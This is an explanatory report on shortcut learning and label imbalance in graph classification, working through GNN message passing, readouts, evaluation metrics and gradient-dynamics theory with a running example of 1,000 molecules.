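# Shortcut learning and label imbalance in graph classification

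## What is a shortcut in graph classification, and what does label imbalance mean?

Graph classification is the task of predicting one label for a whole graph, for instance whether a molecule causes mutations or whether a protein is an enzyme. A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds. Most current graph classifiers are neural networks fitted to a training set, which is a collection of graphs with known labels.

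A small part of a graph often determines its label. For example, one group of atoms may make a molecule toxic regardless of the rest of its structure. The part that determines the label is the deciding substructure, which many papers call the causal subgraph. Training sets rarely mark it. They also contain other patterns that happen to occur with the label, and they may have nine molecules of one class for every molecule of another. A network trained on such data may rely on those patterns, or predict the majority label for nearly every graph. In either case, it can still have high accuracy.

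### From a molecule to a predicted label

Acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, has four atoms besides its hydrogens. An outer carbon is bonded to a central carbon, which is also bonded to two oxygens, one by a double bond and one by a single bond. As a graph, the molecule has four nodes and three edges. Each node $v$ has a feature vector $x_v$, here (1, 0) for carbon and (0, 1) for oxygen, and each edge has a vector that encodes the bond type. *A Survey of Imbalanced Learning on Graphs* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) puts the node features in one matrix and the edge features in another.

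A message-passing network repeatedly updates each node's vector from those of its neighbours. The graph isomorphism network (GIN), which Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, introduced, has one of the shortest update rules. It starts from $h_v^{(0)} = x_v$, and layer $k$ computes

$$h_v^{(k)} = \mathrm{MLP}^{(k)}\Big((1+\epsilon^{(k)})\,h_v^{(k-1)} + \sum_{u \in \mathcal{N}(v)} h_u^{(k-1)}\Big).$$

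Here $\mathcal{N}(v)$ is the set of neighbours of $v$, $\epsilon^{(k)}$ is a fixed or trainable number, and MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, a small ordinary neural network. In acetic acid, with $\epsilon$ set to zero, the first layer adds the central carbon's own vector (1, 0), the other carbon's (1, 0) and (0, 1) for each of the two oxygens. The sum, (2, 2), goes into the MLP. The outer carbon's input is (2, 0). After a second layer, the outer carbon's vector also depends on the oxygens two bonds away, and after $k$ layers each atom's vector reflects the structure up to $k$ bonds away. This version has no term for edge features, so the two oxygens, which differ only in their bonds, get identical vectors at every layer. Extended versions add an edge term to each neighbour's contribution.

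The readout then combines all node vectors into one vector for the graph. With a sum over the last layer $K$, it is

$$h_G = \sum_{v} h_v^{(K)}.$$

Xu and colleagues showed that a sum can preserve how many times each element occurs, whereas a mean preserves only the proportions and a maximum preserves only which elements are present. Their GIN joins the sums from all layers end to end.

A final layer turns $h_G$ into a probability $p_\theta(c \mid G)$ for each class $c$, where $\theta$ stands for all trainable numbers in the network. Training looks for the $\theta$ that minimises the average cross-entropy over the $N$ training graphs:

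$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid G_i).$$

Every graph has the same weight in this formula, so a class with nine times as many graphs contributes nine times as many terms. The loss depends only on the probability of the correct label, regardless of which atoms produced it, and the readout mixes contributions from all of them.

### What makes a feature a shortcut

The term "shortcut" comes from work on neural networks in general. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) classifies decision rules by the data on which they work. Some rules fail even on the training data. Overfitted rules work on the training data but fail on new samples from the same source. Shortcut rules also work on those new samples and fail only on data from a different distribution, where the intended rule would still work. In the paper's toy example,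 a network had to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars in the training data were always at the top right or bottom left, and the network learned position instead of shape. A test set split off at random has the same regularity, so it cannot reveal the problem.

Younesian, Azzolin and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance*, applied the idea to graphs. In their formulation, a graph contains a causal subgraph, which determines the label, and a spurious subgraph, which only correlates with it. For one experiment, they generated 1,000 random graphs with coloured nodes and attached one of two small motifs to each, which determined its label. Every training graph also received an extra node, purple for one label and cyan for the other, but the test graphs did not. Four common message-passing networks,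 including GIN, averaged between 51% and 60% accuracy on the test graphs, where guessing gives about 50%. The colour signal was deliberately strong (the purple and cyan features had the value 100, while ordinary colours had 1), so the result shows that a strong shortcut can displace a learnable motif, but not how often a weak one does.

The word "shortcut" can refer to a pattern in the data or to a model's reliance on that pattern. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls the pattern a spurious correlation and uses "shortcut" only when a model bases its decisions on it. The graph literature commonly applies the word to the feature as well. This report follows that usage and defines a shortcut as a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it and may not predict it elsewhere. A network *uses* the shortcut when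 its predictions depend on it. The survey's distinction still matters because a correlation in the data does no harm to a network that ignores it. The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world (waterbirds appear over water more often than landbirds) from those that sampling creates, such as a photographer's signature that happens to be only on the waterbird pictures.

### Four conditions that can occur separately

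Class imbalance means that classes have unequal numbers of training graphs. It is normal in drug discovery, where few compounds are active against a given biological target (Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2021, *Imbalanced Graph Classification via Graph-of-Graph Neural Networks*). The usual measure is the imbalance ratio, which is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest.

Within-class structural imbalance means unequal numbers of graphs per structural type inside one class. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *TopoImb*, illustrate it with Mutag, a dataset of molecules labelled for mutagenicity. Some mutagenic molecules contain an NO₂ group and others an NH₂ group, and the NO₂ molecules are far more numerous. The paper models the vectors $x$ of the graphs in class $c$ as a mixture of $K$ clusters,

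$$p(x \mid c) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k^c\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k^c, \rho_k^c),$$

in which each cluster is a normal distribution with its own mean $\mu_k^c$ and covariance $\rho_k^c$, and $\pi_k^c$ is the share of the class that belongs to it. Balance means $\pi_k^c = 1/K$ for every cluster. Unlike the class sizes, these shares are not written down anywhere in the dataset, which makes the imbalance harder to notice. NH₂ is scarce in this example, but it is no shortcut, because it is a deciding substructure in its own right.

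A label-correlated substructure, by contrast, decides nothing. It is merely more frequent in one class than in another, and so offers a shortcut.

The remaining condition concerns the relation between training and test data. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) defines label shift as a change in the class proportions $p(y)$ while the distribution of inputs within each class, $p(x \mid y)$, stays the same. The paper's example is a pneumonia classifier trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease and still used during a winter outbreak, when pneumonia is much more common but looks the same on an X-ray.

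Small changes to a set of 1,000 molecules produce each condition without the other. In the table, M and M′ are motifs that make a molecule active, and R is a ring that has no effect on activity.

| Condition | Active / inactive in training | Deciding substructure | Ring R in active / inactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class imbalance | 100 / 900 | M in all 100 active | 50 / 450 |
| Within-class structural imbalance | 500 / 500 | M in 450 active, M′ in 50 | 250 / 250 |
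| Label-correlated substructure | 500 / 500 | M in all 500 active | 400 / 100 |
| Label shift | 500 / 500 (test set: 100 / 900) | M in all 500 active | 250 / 250 (test set: 50 / 450) |

Whether R can serve as a shortcut depends on how its frequency differs *between* the classes, not on how evenly it is distributed inside each one. The correlated ring splits the active molecules 400 to 100, so one could also describe it as an imbalance inside a class. Only a perfect correlation, like the coloured nodes of Younesian and colleagues, leaves each class uniform. But a ring present in 90% of active and 90% of inactive molecules is unevenly distributed inside both classes and gives no information about the label.

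Real datasets outside graph learning also show that spurious correlation and class imbalance can occur separately. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) examined twelve image, text and medical-record datasets. By their criteria, a set of cat and dog photographs had only a spurious correlation, a set of clinical notes had only class imbalance, and a set of sentence pairs had only what they call attribute imbalance, an uneven spread of a property that is not specific to any label. (Attribute imbalance resembles within-class structural imbalance, but NO₂ and NH₂ are related to the label.) Datasets often have more than one of these problems. The Waterbirds images had all three, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed the rarest combination of bird and background.

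The terms used in the graph literature blur these distinctions. *IGL-Bench* (Qin, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of methods for imbalanced graph data, defines topology imbalance for whole graphs as an uneven distribution of graph sizes. It then tests TopoImb, a method designed for scarce motifs, on datasets skewed by size. Liu and colleagues list uneven sizes and uneven motif groups as separate problems, which is safer because a result about one may not hold for the other.

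An experiment on class imbalance can also introduce unreported label shift. Wang and colleagues made one class outnumber the other 9 to 1 in the training and validation sets. On NCI1, a set of 4,110 molecules in two classes, plain GIN then scored 18.9% on F1-micro, which equals accuracy for single-label problems. This is well below the 50% expected from random guessing, probably because the test set was skewed the other way. NCI1 is almost evenly divided, so if the training and validation sets contain about 1,800 molecules of one class and 200 of the other, the class that was scarce in training makes up the majority of the remaining molecules by roughly seven to one. The paper does not give the test proportions, but if this explanation is right, the low score reflects both class imbalance and label shift.

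### A running example: 1,000 molecules

Suppose a training set has 100 active and 900 inactive molecules. Motif M occurs in every active molecule and in no inactive one, so it is the deciding substructure. Ring R occurs in 80 of the active and 180 of the inactive molecules. A group, in the sense common in this field, comprises all graphs that share both a label and the presence or absence of the shortcut. There are four:

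| | With ring R | Without ring R | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active (all contain M) | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Inactive (none contains M) | 180 | 720 | 900 |

The imbalance ratio is 9. The presence or absence of the ring predicts the correct label for the 80 active molecules that have it and the 720 inactive molecules that lack it, so the aligned fraction, α, is 800/1,000 = 0.8.

Besides the correct rule, "active if M", a model could learn two flawed rules. The majority default, "always inactive", ignores the molecule, so its accuracy depends only on the class proportions. The shortcut rule, "active if R", predicts activity from the presence of ring R. Two changes to the data distinguish these rules. Adding ring R to a molecule that lacks it switches the shortcut rule's prediction to "active", while the default still predicts "inactive". Changing the ratio of active to inactive molecules, without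 changing the makeup of either class, changes the default's accuracy but leaves the shortcut rule's at 80%.

In a trained network the two failures can overlap. Consider a network that has picked up R and nothing else. Bayes' theorem gives the probability it should assign to a molecule with the ring:

$$P(\text{active} \mid R) = \frac{P(R \mid \text{active})}{P(R)} \times P(\text{active}) = \frac{0.80}{0.26} \times 0.10 \approx 0.31.$$

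Yang and colleagues use a factorisation of this kind to separate the types of skew, with the correlation entering through the fraction and class imbalance through the last term. The ring triples the probability that a molecule is active, but only to 31%, because active molecules are scarce. Without the ring the probability is 20/740, or about 3%. If the network labels a molecule active only above 50%, it labels all 1,000 inactive. It then appears to have defaulted to the majority class, although its probabilities still depend on the shortcut. Class weighting, or anything else that pushes the 31% past the cutoff, will make the shortcut show in the labels. Once a network has learned M, R adds no information, but training may still settle on R because of how gradient descent treats easy and frequent patterns.

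### What the metrics register

Accuracy, the share of all graphs classified correctly, ranks the two flawed rules in the wrong order for most purposes. "Always inactive" scores 90% without finding a single active molecule, while the shortcut rule, "active if R", scores 80%. Mean per-class accuracy, also called balanced accuracy, averages the share correct within each class. "Always inactive" classifies 0% of the active molecules and 100% of the inactive ones correctly, so it scores 50%. "Active if R" classifies 80 of the 100 active molecules and 720 of the 900 inactive ones correctly, which is 80% of each class, so it scores 80%.

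| Rule | Accuracy | Mean per-class accuracy | Macro-F1 | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always inactive | 90% | 50% | 0.47 | 0% |
| Active if R | 80% | 80% | 0.66 | 0% |
| Active if M | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |

Macro-F1 also accounts for false alarms. The F1 score for a class is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predictions of that class that are correct) and recall (the share of that class correctly identified). Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of these scores across classes. "Active if R" correctly identifies 80% of the active molecules, but only 80 of its 260 "active" predictions are correct, so its F1 is 0.44 for the active class, compared with 0.88 for the inactive class.

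Per-class figures are the appropriate way to check whether a classifier defaults to the majority class. The benchmark *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026) gives an example from node classification, where each node has its own label. At an imbalance ratio of 10, methods that used only the graph's connections had almost no recall on the scarce classes of two citation networks, but much higher recall on the large ones. Per-class figures cannot show, however, that a classifier uses the right substructure. The rule "active if R" is 80% accurate and does reasonably well in both classes, because the presence or absence of the ring usually matches the label in each.

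Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst, avoids that problem. "Active if R" misclassifies all 20 active molecules without the ring and all 180 inactive molecules with it, so it scores 0%. The default also scores 0%, because it misclassifies both active groups. The minimum alone therefore does not show which failure occurred, so one has to look at all four group accuracies. The calculation also requires someone to have identified R beforehand. Yang and colleagues add that raising worst-group accuracy can lower precision in the worst class, and they recommend looking at more than one measure.

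Another check is to use an unbiased test set, in which the shortcut carries no information about the label. If half of the active and half of the inactive test molecules contain R, the accuracy of "active if R" drops to 50% in each class, while that of "active if M" stays at 100%.

The ring affects the scores of the network that assigns 31% and 3%, but no metric computed from its predicted labels shows this. AUC-ROC does, which is one reason to report it alongside the other metrics, as Qin and colleagues do. It is the probability that a randomly chosen active molecule gets a higher score than a randomly chosen inactive one, with ties counted as half. A constant prediction has an AUC-ROC of 0.5, and this network has 0.8. However, a value above 0.5 does not show which substructure is responsible.

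Under label shift, when only the class proportions change, mean per-class accuracy and AUC-ROC stay the same. Accuracy changes, and so does macro-F1, because precision depends on how common each class is. If the test set held equal numbers of active and inactive molecules, with R as frequent within each class as before, the macro-F1 of the rule "active if R" would rise from 0.66 to 0.80.

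## Why does a skewed training set favour the wrong pattern?

A pattern can predict the label in a training set by coincidence, and coincidences are more likely when one class has few examples. Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, calculated how likely. In their model, the minority class has $n$ examples and the majority class has $nk$, so $k$ is the imbalance ratio. An irrelevant feature is present in each example with probability 1/2, whatever the class. The probability that it has the same value in all $n$ minority examples is

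$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n = 2^{1-n},$$

because the examples can agree in two ways, all having the feature or all lacking it. A single example always agrees with itself, and each further example halves the probability.

Suppose a training set has five active molecules, and there are 1,000 irrelevant substructures that each occur in half of all molecules. Each has a 1 in 16 chance of matching all five, so on average about 62 do. (This average holds even if the substructures overlap, as real ones do. Overlap only makes the matches come in clumps.)

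A perfect shortcut must match all the active molecules and have the opposite value in all the inactive ones. With five inactive molecules, each of the 62 substructures that match the active molecules has a 1 in 32 chance of meeting the second condition, so about two remain. With 45 inactive molecules, the chance is $2^{-45}$, and effectively none remain. Even if a substructure needs the opposite value in only 32 or more of the 45, an average of just 0.2 substructures remain. Extra majority examples therefore help to expose coincidences, as Hackstein and Bender point out, because the feature's observed frequency in the majority class gets closer to its true value of one half as that class grows.

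If a feature is rare in the majority class, few majority examples can show that it doesn't predict the minority class. Hackstein and Bender give the example of a copyright tag on photographs, where almost no majority image has the tag and so almost none can count against it. But a rare feature is also unlikely to appear in every minority example by chance, so something else has to make it common there. A substructure found in 1% of molecules would occur by chance in all of five independent active molecules with probability $0.01^5$, or one in ten billion.

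A skewed training set can favour the wrong pattern when its few minority examples are related. Suppose a training set has 45 inactive molecules and five active ones, and the five are variants of one parent compound that keep all of its substructures. The five then amount to one independent draw. Out of 1,000 substructures that each occur in 1% of molecules, about ten will be in the parent, and so in all five variants. Each of the ten is absent from all 45 inactive molecules with probability $0.99^{45} \approx 0.64$, which leaves about six shortcuts that separate the two classes perfectly in the training set. If the five active molecules were independent, there would be practically none.

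In the running example of 100 active and 900 inactive molecules, chance does not plausibly explain the correlation between ring R and activity. Ring R occurs in 26% of all the molecules, so 100 drawn at random would include about 26 with the ring, compared with the 80 among the active molecules. The correlation must have another cause, such as similarities between related molecules or the way someone selected them.

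Hackstein and Bender also ran a simulation, using images rather than graphs. They used Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, and took 90% of the minority images and 10% of the majority images from one hospital. They kept the minority class at 100 images and increased the majority class. Average accuracy over the four groups was lowest at $k = 1$, where the classifier relied partly on the hospital's colour saturation. Accuracy rose at moderate imbalance and fell again at $k = 30$.

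The correlation stayed the same, with an aligned fraction of 0.9 at every $k$, but the number of majority images from the misleading hospital grew from 10 to 300. The minority class always had only 10 images from elsewhere. The first change in accuracy fits the argument about exposing coincidences. Hackstein and Bender attribute the later decline to the harm that severe imbalance does to training, even though they had balanced the classes within each batch. The classifier was an image network pretrained on a large photograph collection, so accuracy may start to fall at a different $k$ in a graph network trained from scratch.

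In the other image tests, the size of the minority class seemed to matter more than the imbalance ratio $k$. With 100 minority images and ordinary training, raising $k$ from 10 to 30 lowered the F1 score by 1.6 to 4.0 points across three datasets. Doubling the minority class at $k = 10$ raised the score by 4.4 to 7.3 points, although this also doubled the majority class.

### Which feature a network learns first

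A network may use ring R even when motif M is also present and predicts the label perfectly. The usual explanation is simplicity bias, a tendency of networks trained by gradient descent to learn simple features before complex ones. Younesian and colleagues apply this idea, which comes from general research on neural networks, to graph classifiers. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) turned it into a condition one can calculate.

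In their model, example $i$ has a label $y_i$ and a shortcut value $a_i$, each either +1 or −1, and the two agree in a fraction α of the examples. The network's output $h(x)$ is positive when it predicts the class +1. A training step on one example also changes the output for others. The neural tangent kernel $K(x_j, x_i)$ measures how strongly a step on example $i$ affects example $j$, and in an infinitely wide network it stays constant during training. Fazla and Hashemi assume that it has the form

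$$K(x_j, x_i) = \beta_c\, y_j y_i + \beta_s\, a_j a_i,$$

where $\beta_c$ is the strength of the deciding feature and $\beta_s$ that of the shortcut. At the start of training the average output is zero, and every example pushes towards its own label with the same force. The expected output then changes at the rate

$$\frac{d h(x_j)}{dt}\bigg|_{t=0} = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K(x_j, x_i)\, y_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\beta_c\, y_j + (2\alpha - 1)\,\beta_s\, a_j\Big].$$

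The factor $2\alpha - 1$ is the fraction of aligned examples minus the fraction of misaligned ones, which push the shortcut in opposite directions. The network learns the shortcut first if

$$\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c.$$

When this holds, the loss on aligned examples falls, while the loss on misaligned examples initially rises above log 2, the loss from giving two classes equal probability.

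For ring R, α is 0.8 and the factor is 0.6, so the network learns R first only if R is more than 1.67 times as strong as motif M. This ratio would have to exceed 1.11 at α = 0.95 and 5 at α = 0.6. If the two features are equally strong, the network learns M first at any α below 1. An extension of the theorem shows that shortcuts can also combine. Two shortcuts, each as strong as M and each with α = 0.8, contribute 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, compared with 1 for M. For molecules that conflict with both shortcuts, the network's predictions therefore move towards the wrong label at first, which neither shortcut could cause alone.

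Strength here means kernel strength, which grows with the square of a feature's size. In a linear model, doubling the number that encodes the ring quadruples $\beta_s$. The number encoding ring R would therefore need to be only $\sqrt{1.67} \approx 1.29$ times as large as the one encoding M. Fazla and Hashemi checked their condition with a toy experiment. They fed a linear model the inputs $\beta_c y$ and $\beta_s a$, and reported that the change in behaviour followed the condition as stated. But with those inputs the kernel strengths are $\beta_c^2$ and $\beta_s^2$, so the theorem's boundary lies elsewhere. The experiment therefore supports the direction of the effect better than the exact threshold.

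The condition also assumes that the network starts from symmetric random weights and that separate sets of weights process the deciding feature and the shortcut. A message-passing network does not fit the second assumption, because it uses the same small network to process every atom. The theorem covers only an initial period of unspecified length, so a network that begins with R may still learn M later, and its final predictions may then depend mostly on M. On real data, the Waterbirds photographs, Fazla and Hashemi observed that the background's contribution in an ordinary image network settled much earlier in training than the bird's.

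In *Graph Neural Tangent Kernel*, Du, Hou and colleagues (2019) derived the equivalent kernel for infinitely wide graph neural networks and obtained strong results with it on graph classification datasets. Infinite width is therefore a workable idealisation for graph classifiers too, but these results don't establish whether the kernel ever splits neatly into a deciding part and a shortcut part.

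Kernel theory also leaves out a central ability of neural networks, building new features during training. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) includes this ability in its analysis of one problem. The label depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither is informative alone, while a third input provides a simple linear shortcut. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small batch of examples, provably learns the shortcut first. With the shortcut present, an amount of data that would otherwise be enough to learn the true rule is no longer enough. A motif also consists of atoms that are informative only in combination, although the result does not concern graphs.

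The order in which a network learns features also depends on the optimiser. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, added one bright pixel to images of handwritten digits, whose position revealed the digit. An image network trained with SGD learned the stronger feature first, while one trained with Muon, a newer optimiser, learned both at the same time. When the pixel was faint, the digit's shape was the stronger feature, and the SGD network relied on the pixel less than the Muon network did. As the pixel became brighter, the SGD network came to rely on it more than the Muon network did. Simplicity bias can therefore protect against a weak shortcut, which agrees with Fazla and Hashemi's condition.

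### The pull of the majority class

The condition contains α but not the class sizes. Their effect on early training is the subject of Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*. Every step of gradient descent follows the sum of two gradients, one from each class. Let $C$ be the length of the majority gradient divided by that of the minority gradient, and φ the angle between them. A small step lowers the minority loss only if

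$$1 + C\cos\varphi > 0.$$

With gradients of equal length, any angle below 180° satisfies this condition. At the start of training, $C$ is roughly the imbalance ratio, so with a ratio of 9 the angle must be below about 96°. If the angle between the two classes' gradients is larger, the network improves on the majority class and gets worse on the minority class.

In an experiment with a ratio of 60 to 1, accuracy on the majority class rose to 100% within the first pass through the data, while accuracy on the minority class fell to zero. Francazi and colleagues then rescaled the two classes' gradients to equal length. After about 200 passes, this version had overtaken the best result that ordinary gradient descent reached in 3,500. Rescaling was not enough with small batches, because each batch contains few minority examples and their average gradient is noisy. At a ratio of 9 to 1, a batch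 of 50 has about five minority examples, and the random error in their average gradient is three times as large as for the majority class.

The argument applies to any classifier trained by gradient descent on cross-entropy, although the experiments used no graphs. We can work through it by hand for the 1,000 molecules. Suppose the final layer receives 1 if a substructure is present and 0 if it is absent. Gradient descent then changes that substructure's weight in proportion to the sum, over the molecules that contain it, of the true label (1 for active, 0 for inactive) minus the predicted probability. A positive sum raises the weight, so the substructure counts more towards a prediction of activity.

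| Weight | When every prediction is 0.5 | When every prediction is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| General tendency to predict "active" | 100 × 0.5 − 900 × 0.5 = −400 | 100 × 0.9 − 900 × 0.1 = 0 |
| Ring R | 80 × 0.5 − 180 × 0.5 = −50 | 80 × 0.9 − 180 × 0.1 = +54 |
| Motif M | 100 × 0.5 = +50 | 100 × 0.9 = +90 |

At first, training mainly pulls the network towards predicting "inactive" for every molecule, because most are inactive. Even the ring counts as evidence against activity, because most molecules that have it are inactive. Once the network has learned that only 10% of molecules are active, the general pull vanishes and the ring's pull reverses towards "active". The ring's pull is then 54/90 = 0.6 times that of M, the same factor that α = 0.8 gives in Fazla and Hashemi's condition. In this simplified account, class imbalance first produces the majority default, and the shortcut and motif compete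 afterwards. A real network learns all three weights at once, so the stages overlap.

The majority class eventually stops dominating. Francazi and colleagues found that learning is governed by the ratio of the classes' gradient lengths, which matches the class sizes early in training but later also depends on how hard each class is. Class weights computed only from class sizes do not account for this difficulty.

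### How more data shifts the choice

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the choice between features by the amount of data instead of the order of learning. They treat a network as a device for describing the training labels in as few bits as possible. A rule $f$ has a fixed cost $L(f)$, the bits needed to describe the rule itself, and a cost $d(f)$ for each example, the extra bits needed to correct its predictions. For $N$ examples the total is

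$$L(f) + N\, d(f).$$

A simple but unreliable rule has a low fixed penalty and a high penalty per example. Its total penalty is therefore lower than that of a more complex, more accurate rule when the number of examples, $N$, is small, but higher when $N$ is large.

To test this, Marty and colleagues trained networks to judge whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's colour was a simple but imperfect shortcut. The networks relied on colour when the training set was small and on shape when it was larger. In another version, the images also had watermarks, which predicted the label better than shape did but required the network to memorise many patterns. The networks then relied on shape at intermediate training set sizes and switched to the watermarks with more data. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976,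 although the switch was gradual in the networks and abrupt in the theory.

Class imbalance changes this calculation even if α stays the same. Motif M predicts every label, so once M is known, specifying the labels takes no more bits. If 80% of the active and 20% of the inactive molecules have ring R, specifying the labels from the ring alone takes another 0.72 bits per molecule in a balanced set. With 100 active and 900 inactive molecules, it takes only 0.36 bits, because "inactive" is usually right anyway. If M takes 300 bits more to describe than R, the switch to M comes at about 415 molecules in the balanced set and about 825 in the imbalanced one. A scarcity of active molecules also favours always predicting the majority class, because using the ring saves only 0.10 bits per molecule over ignoring the molecule, compared with 0.28 in the balanced set.

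The 300 bits are an assumption, and nobody in this line of work has measured such values for molecular motifs. The account predicts that imbalance delays the point at which the deciding substructure becomes worth learning. The watermark result also indicates that collecting more data does not always remove reliance on shortcuts, since a large dataset can make a complicated shortcut worth learning.

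### How the readout treats a repeated substructure

The size of a feature matters in all of these accounts, and in a graph classifier the readout helps to determine it. Consider a molecule with 24 atoms outside any ring, three of which form motif M, plus some number of separate six-atom rings R. Suppose the last layer gives each atom of M a 1 in one coordinate, each ring atom a 1 in another, and all other atoms zeros. The readout then produces these values:

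| Rings | Atoms | Sum: R and M | Mean: R and M | Maximum: R and M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 6 and 3 | 0.20 and 0.10 | 1 and 1 |
| 4 | 48 | 24 and 3 | 0.50 and 0.063 | 1 and 1 |
| 16 | 120 | 96 and 3 | 0.80 and 0.025 | 1 and 1 |

Going from one ring to sixteen multiplies the ring's value by 16 under a sum readout but by only 4 under a mean readout, where the value can't exceed 1. The gradient for a final-layer weight is proportional to this value. A molecule with sixteen rings therefore contributes as much to the gradient for the ring's weight as sixteen one-ring molecules with the same error under a sum, and as much as four under a mean. As a result, a few large, repetitive molecules can make a shortcut much stronger in a network with a sum readout.

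But a mean does not make the motif easier to find, because the ratio of R to M within each molecule is the same under both readouts (2, 8 and 32 in the three rows). The mean limits the ring's value, but it also lowers the motif's from 0.10 to 0.025. Only the maximum is unaffected by repetition, and it would be the wrong choice for a label that depends on how many copies of a pattern a molecule has. These figures also assume that nothing rescales the graph vector before the final layer, but normalisation layers often do.

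*Graph Classification with GNNs* (Kumar and Ramaswamy, 2024) illustrates the dilution with networks trained to detect a chain of an orange, a blue and a green node in 12 × 12 grids of coloured nodes. A graph convolutional network (GCN), a common message-passing design, reached 99.8% accuracy with a mean readout on new grids of the same size. On 13 × 13 grids its accuracy fell to 51.7%, close to guessing, while the version with a maximum readout stayed at 99.1%. The larger grid has 169 nodes instead of 144, so a single chain's share of the mean is 15% smaller, which could be enough to push it past a cutoff fitted to the smaller size.

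These differences matter in practice because simple readouts remain standard. According to the survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), more elaborate methods rarely beat a plain sum or mean by much on graph classification benchmarks. *Generalization Error of Graph Neural Networks in the Mean-field Regime* (2024) derives a smaller upper bound on generalisation error for the mean than for the sum. However, generalisation error is the gap between performance on training data and on new data from the same source. A shortcut works on both, so the smaller bound does not show that the mean is less prone to shortcut learning.

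### How many layers a motif needs

Each message-passing layer carries information across only one bond, so the number of layers limits which motifs a network can recognise. In a nitro group (NO₂), the nitrogen is bonded to both oxygens, so its vector can reflect the whole group after one layer. Opposite atoms in a six-membered ring are three bonds apart, so an atom's vector needs three layers to reflect the whole ring. If a ring decides the label and a nitro group only correlates with it, a two-layer network can represent the nitro group in a single atom's vector, but each atom's vector covers only part of the ring. A network can recognise a single unusual atom, like the coloured nodes that Younesian and colleagues added to their graphs, without any message passing.

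A network may fail to identify a motif even when it has enough layers for the information to arrive. For example, one six-membered ring and two separate three-membered rings can give the same result if all the atoms are identical. Every atom in both graphs has two neighbours with the same vectors as its own, so all the atoms have equal vectors after every layer, and the sum over six atoms is the same for both graphs. According to Kumar and Ramaswamy's summary, standard message-passing networks cannot reliably count patterns of more than three nodes, apart from star shapes. They also stress that such results concern the worst case. Real atoms differ in element and surroundings, and a network may use those differences to recognise a motif even if it cannot count arbitrary copies of its shape.

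More layers bring a further problem, because signals weaken with distance. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GraphSB*, restate a known bound for networks with normalised connections. If node $v$ is $d$ steps from node $u$, the sensitivity of $u$'s vector after $d$ layers to $v$'s original features is at most

$$(\eta_1\eta_2)^{d}\,\big(\hat{A}^{\,d}\big)_{uv}.$$

Here $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ limit the slopes of the trained functions, and $\hat{A}$ is the normalised matrix of connections. In a tree where every node has three branches, the last factor shrinks about threefold with each additional step, to roughly 1/81 after four. *GraphSB* is about classifying nodes, but the bound also holds for graph classifiers because it describes how node vectors form. The bound implies that if the substructure that determines the label is spread over many bonds, it produces a weaker signal than a compact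 shortcut, even in a network deep enough to cover the whole substructure.

### Theory about graph classifiers themselves

Two papers analyse what gradient descent does in networks that label whole graphs. Bechler-Speicher, Amos and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Neural Networks Use Graphs When They Shouldn't*, studied a linear network with one layer and a sum readout. It has one set of weights $w_1$ for each node's own features and another, $w_2$, for those of its neighbours. Summing over all nodes, a node's features enter once for itself and once for each of its neighbours, so the output is

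$$w_1 \cdot \sum_i x_i + w_2 \cdot \sum_i \deg(i)\, x_i,$$

where $\deg(i)$ is the number of neighbours of node $i$. Acetic acid, with two carbons and two oxygens, becomes the totals (2, 2) and (4, 2), the second because the central carbon has three neighbours and every other atom has one. If some weights separate the two classes perfectly, gradient descent converges towards the solution with the smallest $\lVert w_1\rVert^2 + \lVert w_2\rVert^2$ that keeps every graph at a set distance from the decision boundary.

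This solution uses the connections even if the label does not depend on them. When every node has $r$ neighbours, it satisfies $w_2 = r\,w_1$, so the larger of the two totals gets the larger weight. This is again a preference for features with larger values. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues proved that, for some pairs of graph distributions, a network trained on unlimited data from one misclassifies at least a quarter of the graphs from the other, although the same rule, based on node features alone, determines the labels in both. In an experiment of this kind with random connections, a network reached 94.5% accuracy with the edges and 97.5% without them. The same architecture also did better without edges on two standard datasets, Proteins and Enzymes. These shortcuts are unusual because the misleading feature is the whole pattern of connections rather than a particular substructure.

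Kumar and Ramaswamy's work bears more directly on motifs. Their positive training grids contained a connected orange, blue and green chain, and their negative grids lacked at least one of the three colours. A network could therefore separate the two classes by detecting the chain or by checking that all three colours were present. All the networks classified the training data almost perfectly. To see which rule each had learned, Kumar and Ramaswamy tested it on 10,000 grids in which all three colours occurred but never next to each other. A GCN with a mean readout labelled every grid positive. With an attention readout, which learns how much weight to give each node, the GCN labelled 9,940 grids negative, and with a maximum readout it labelled 9,988 negative.

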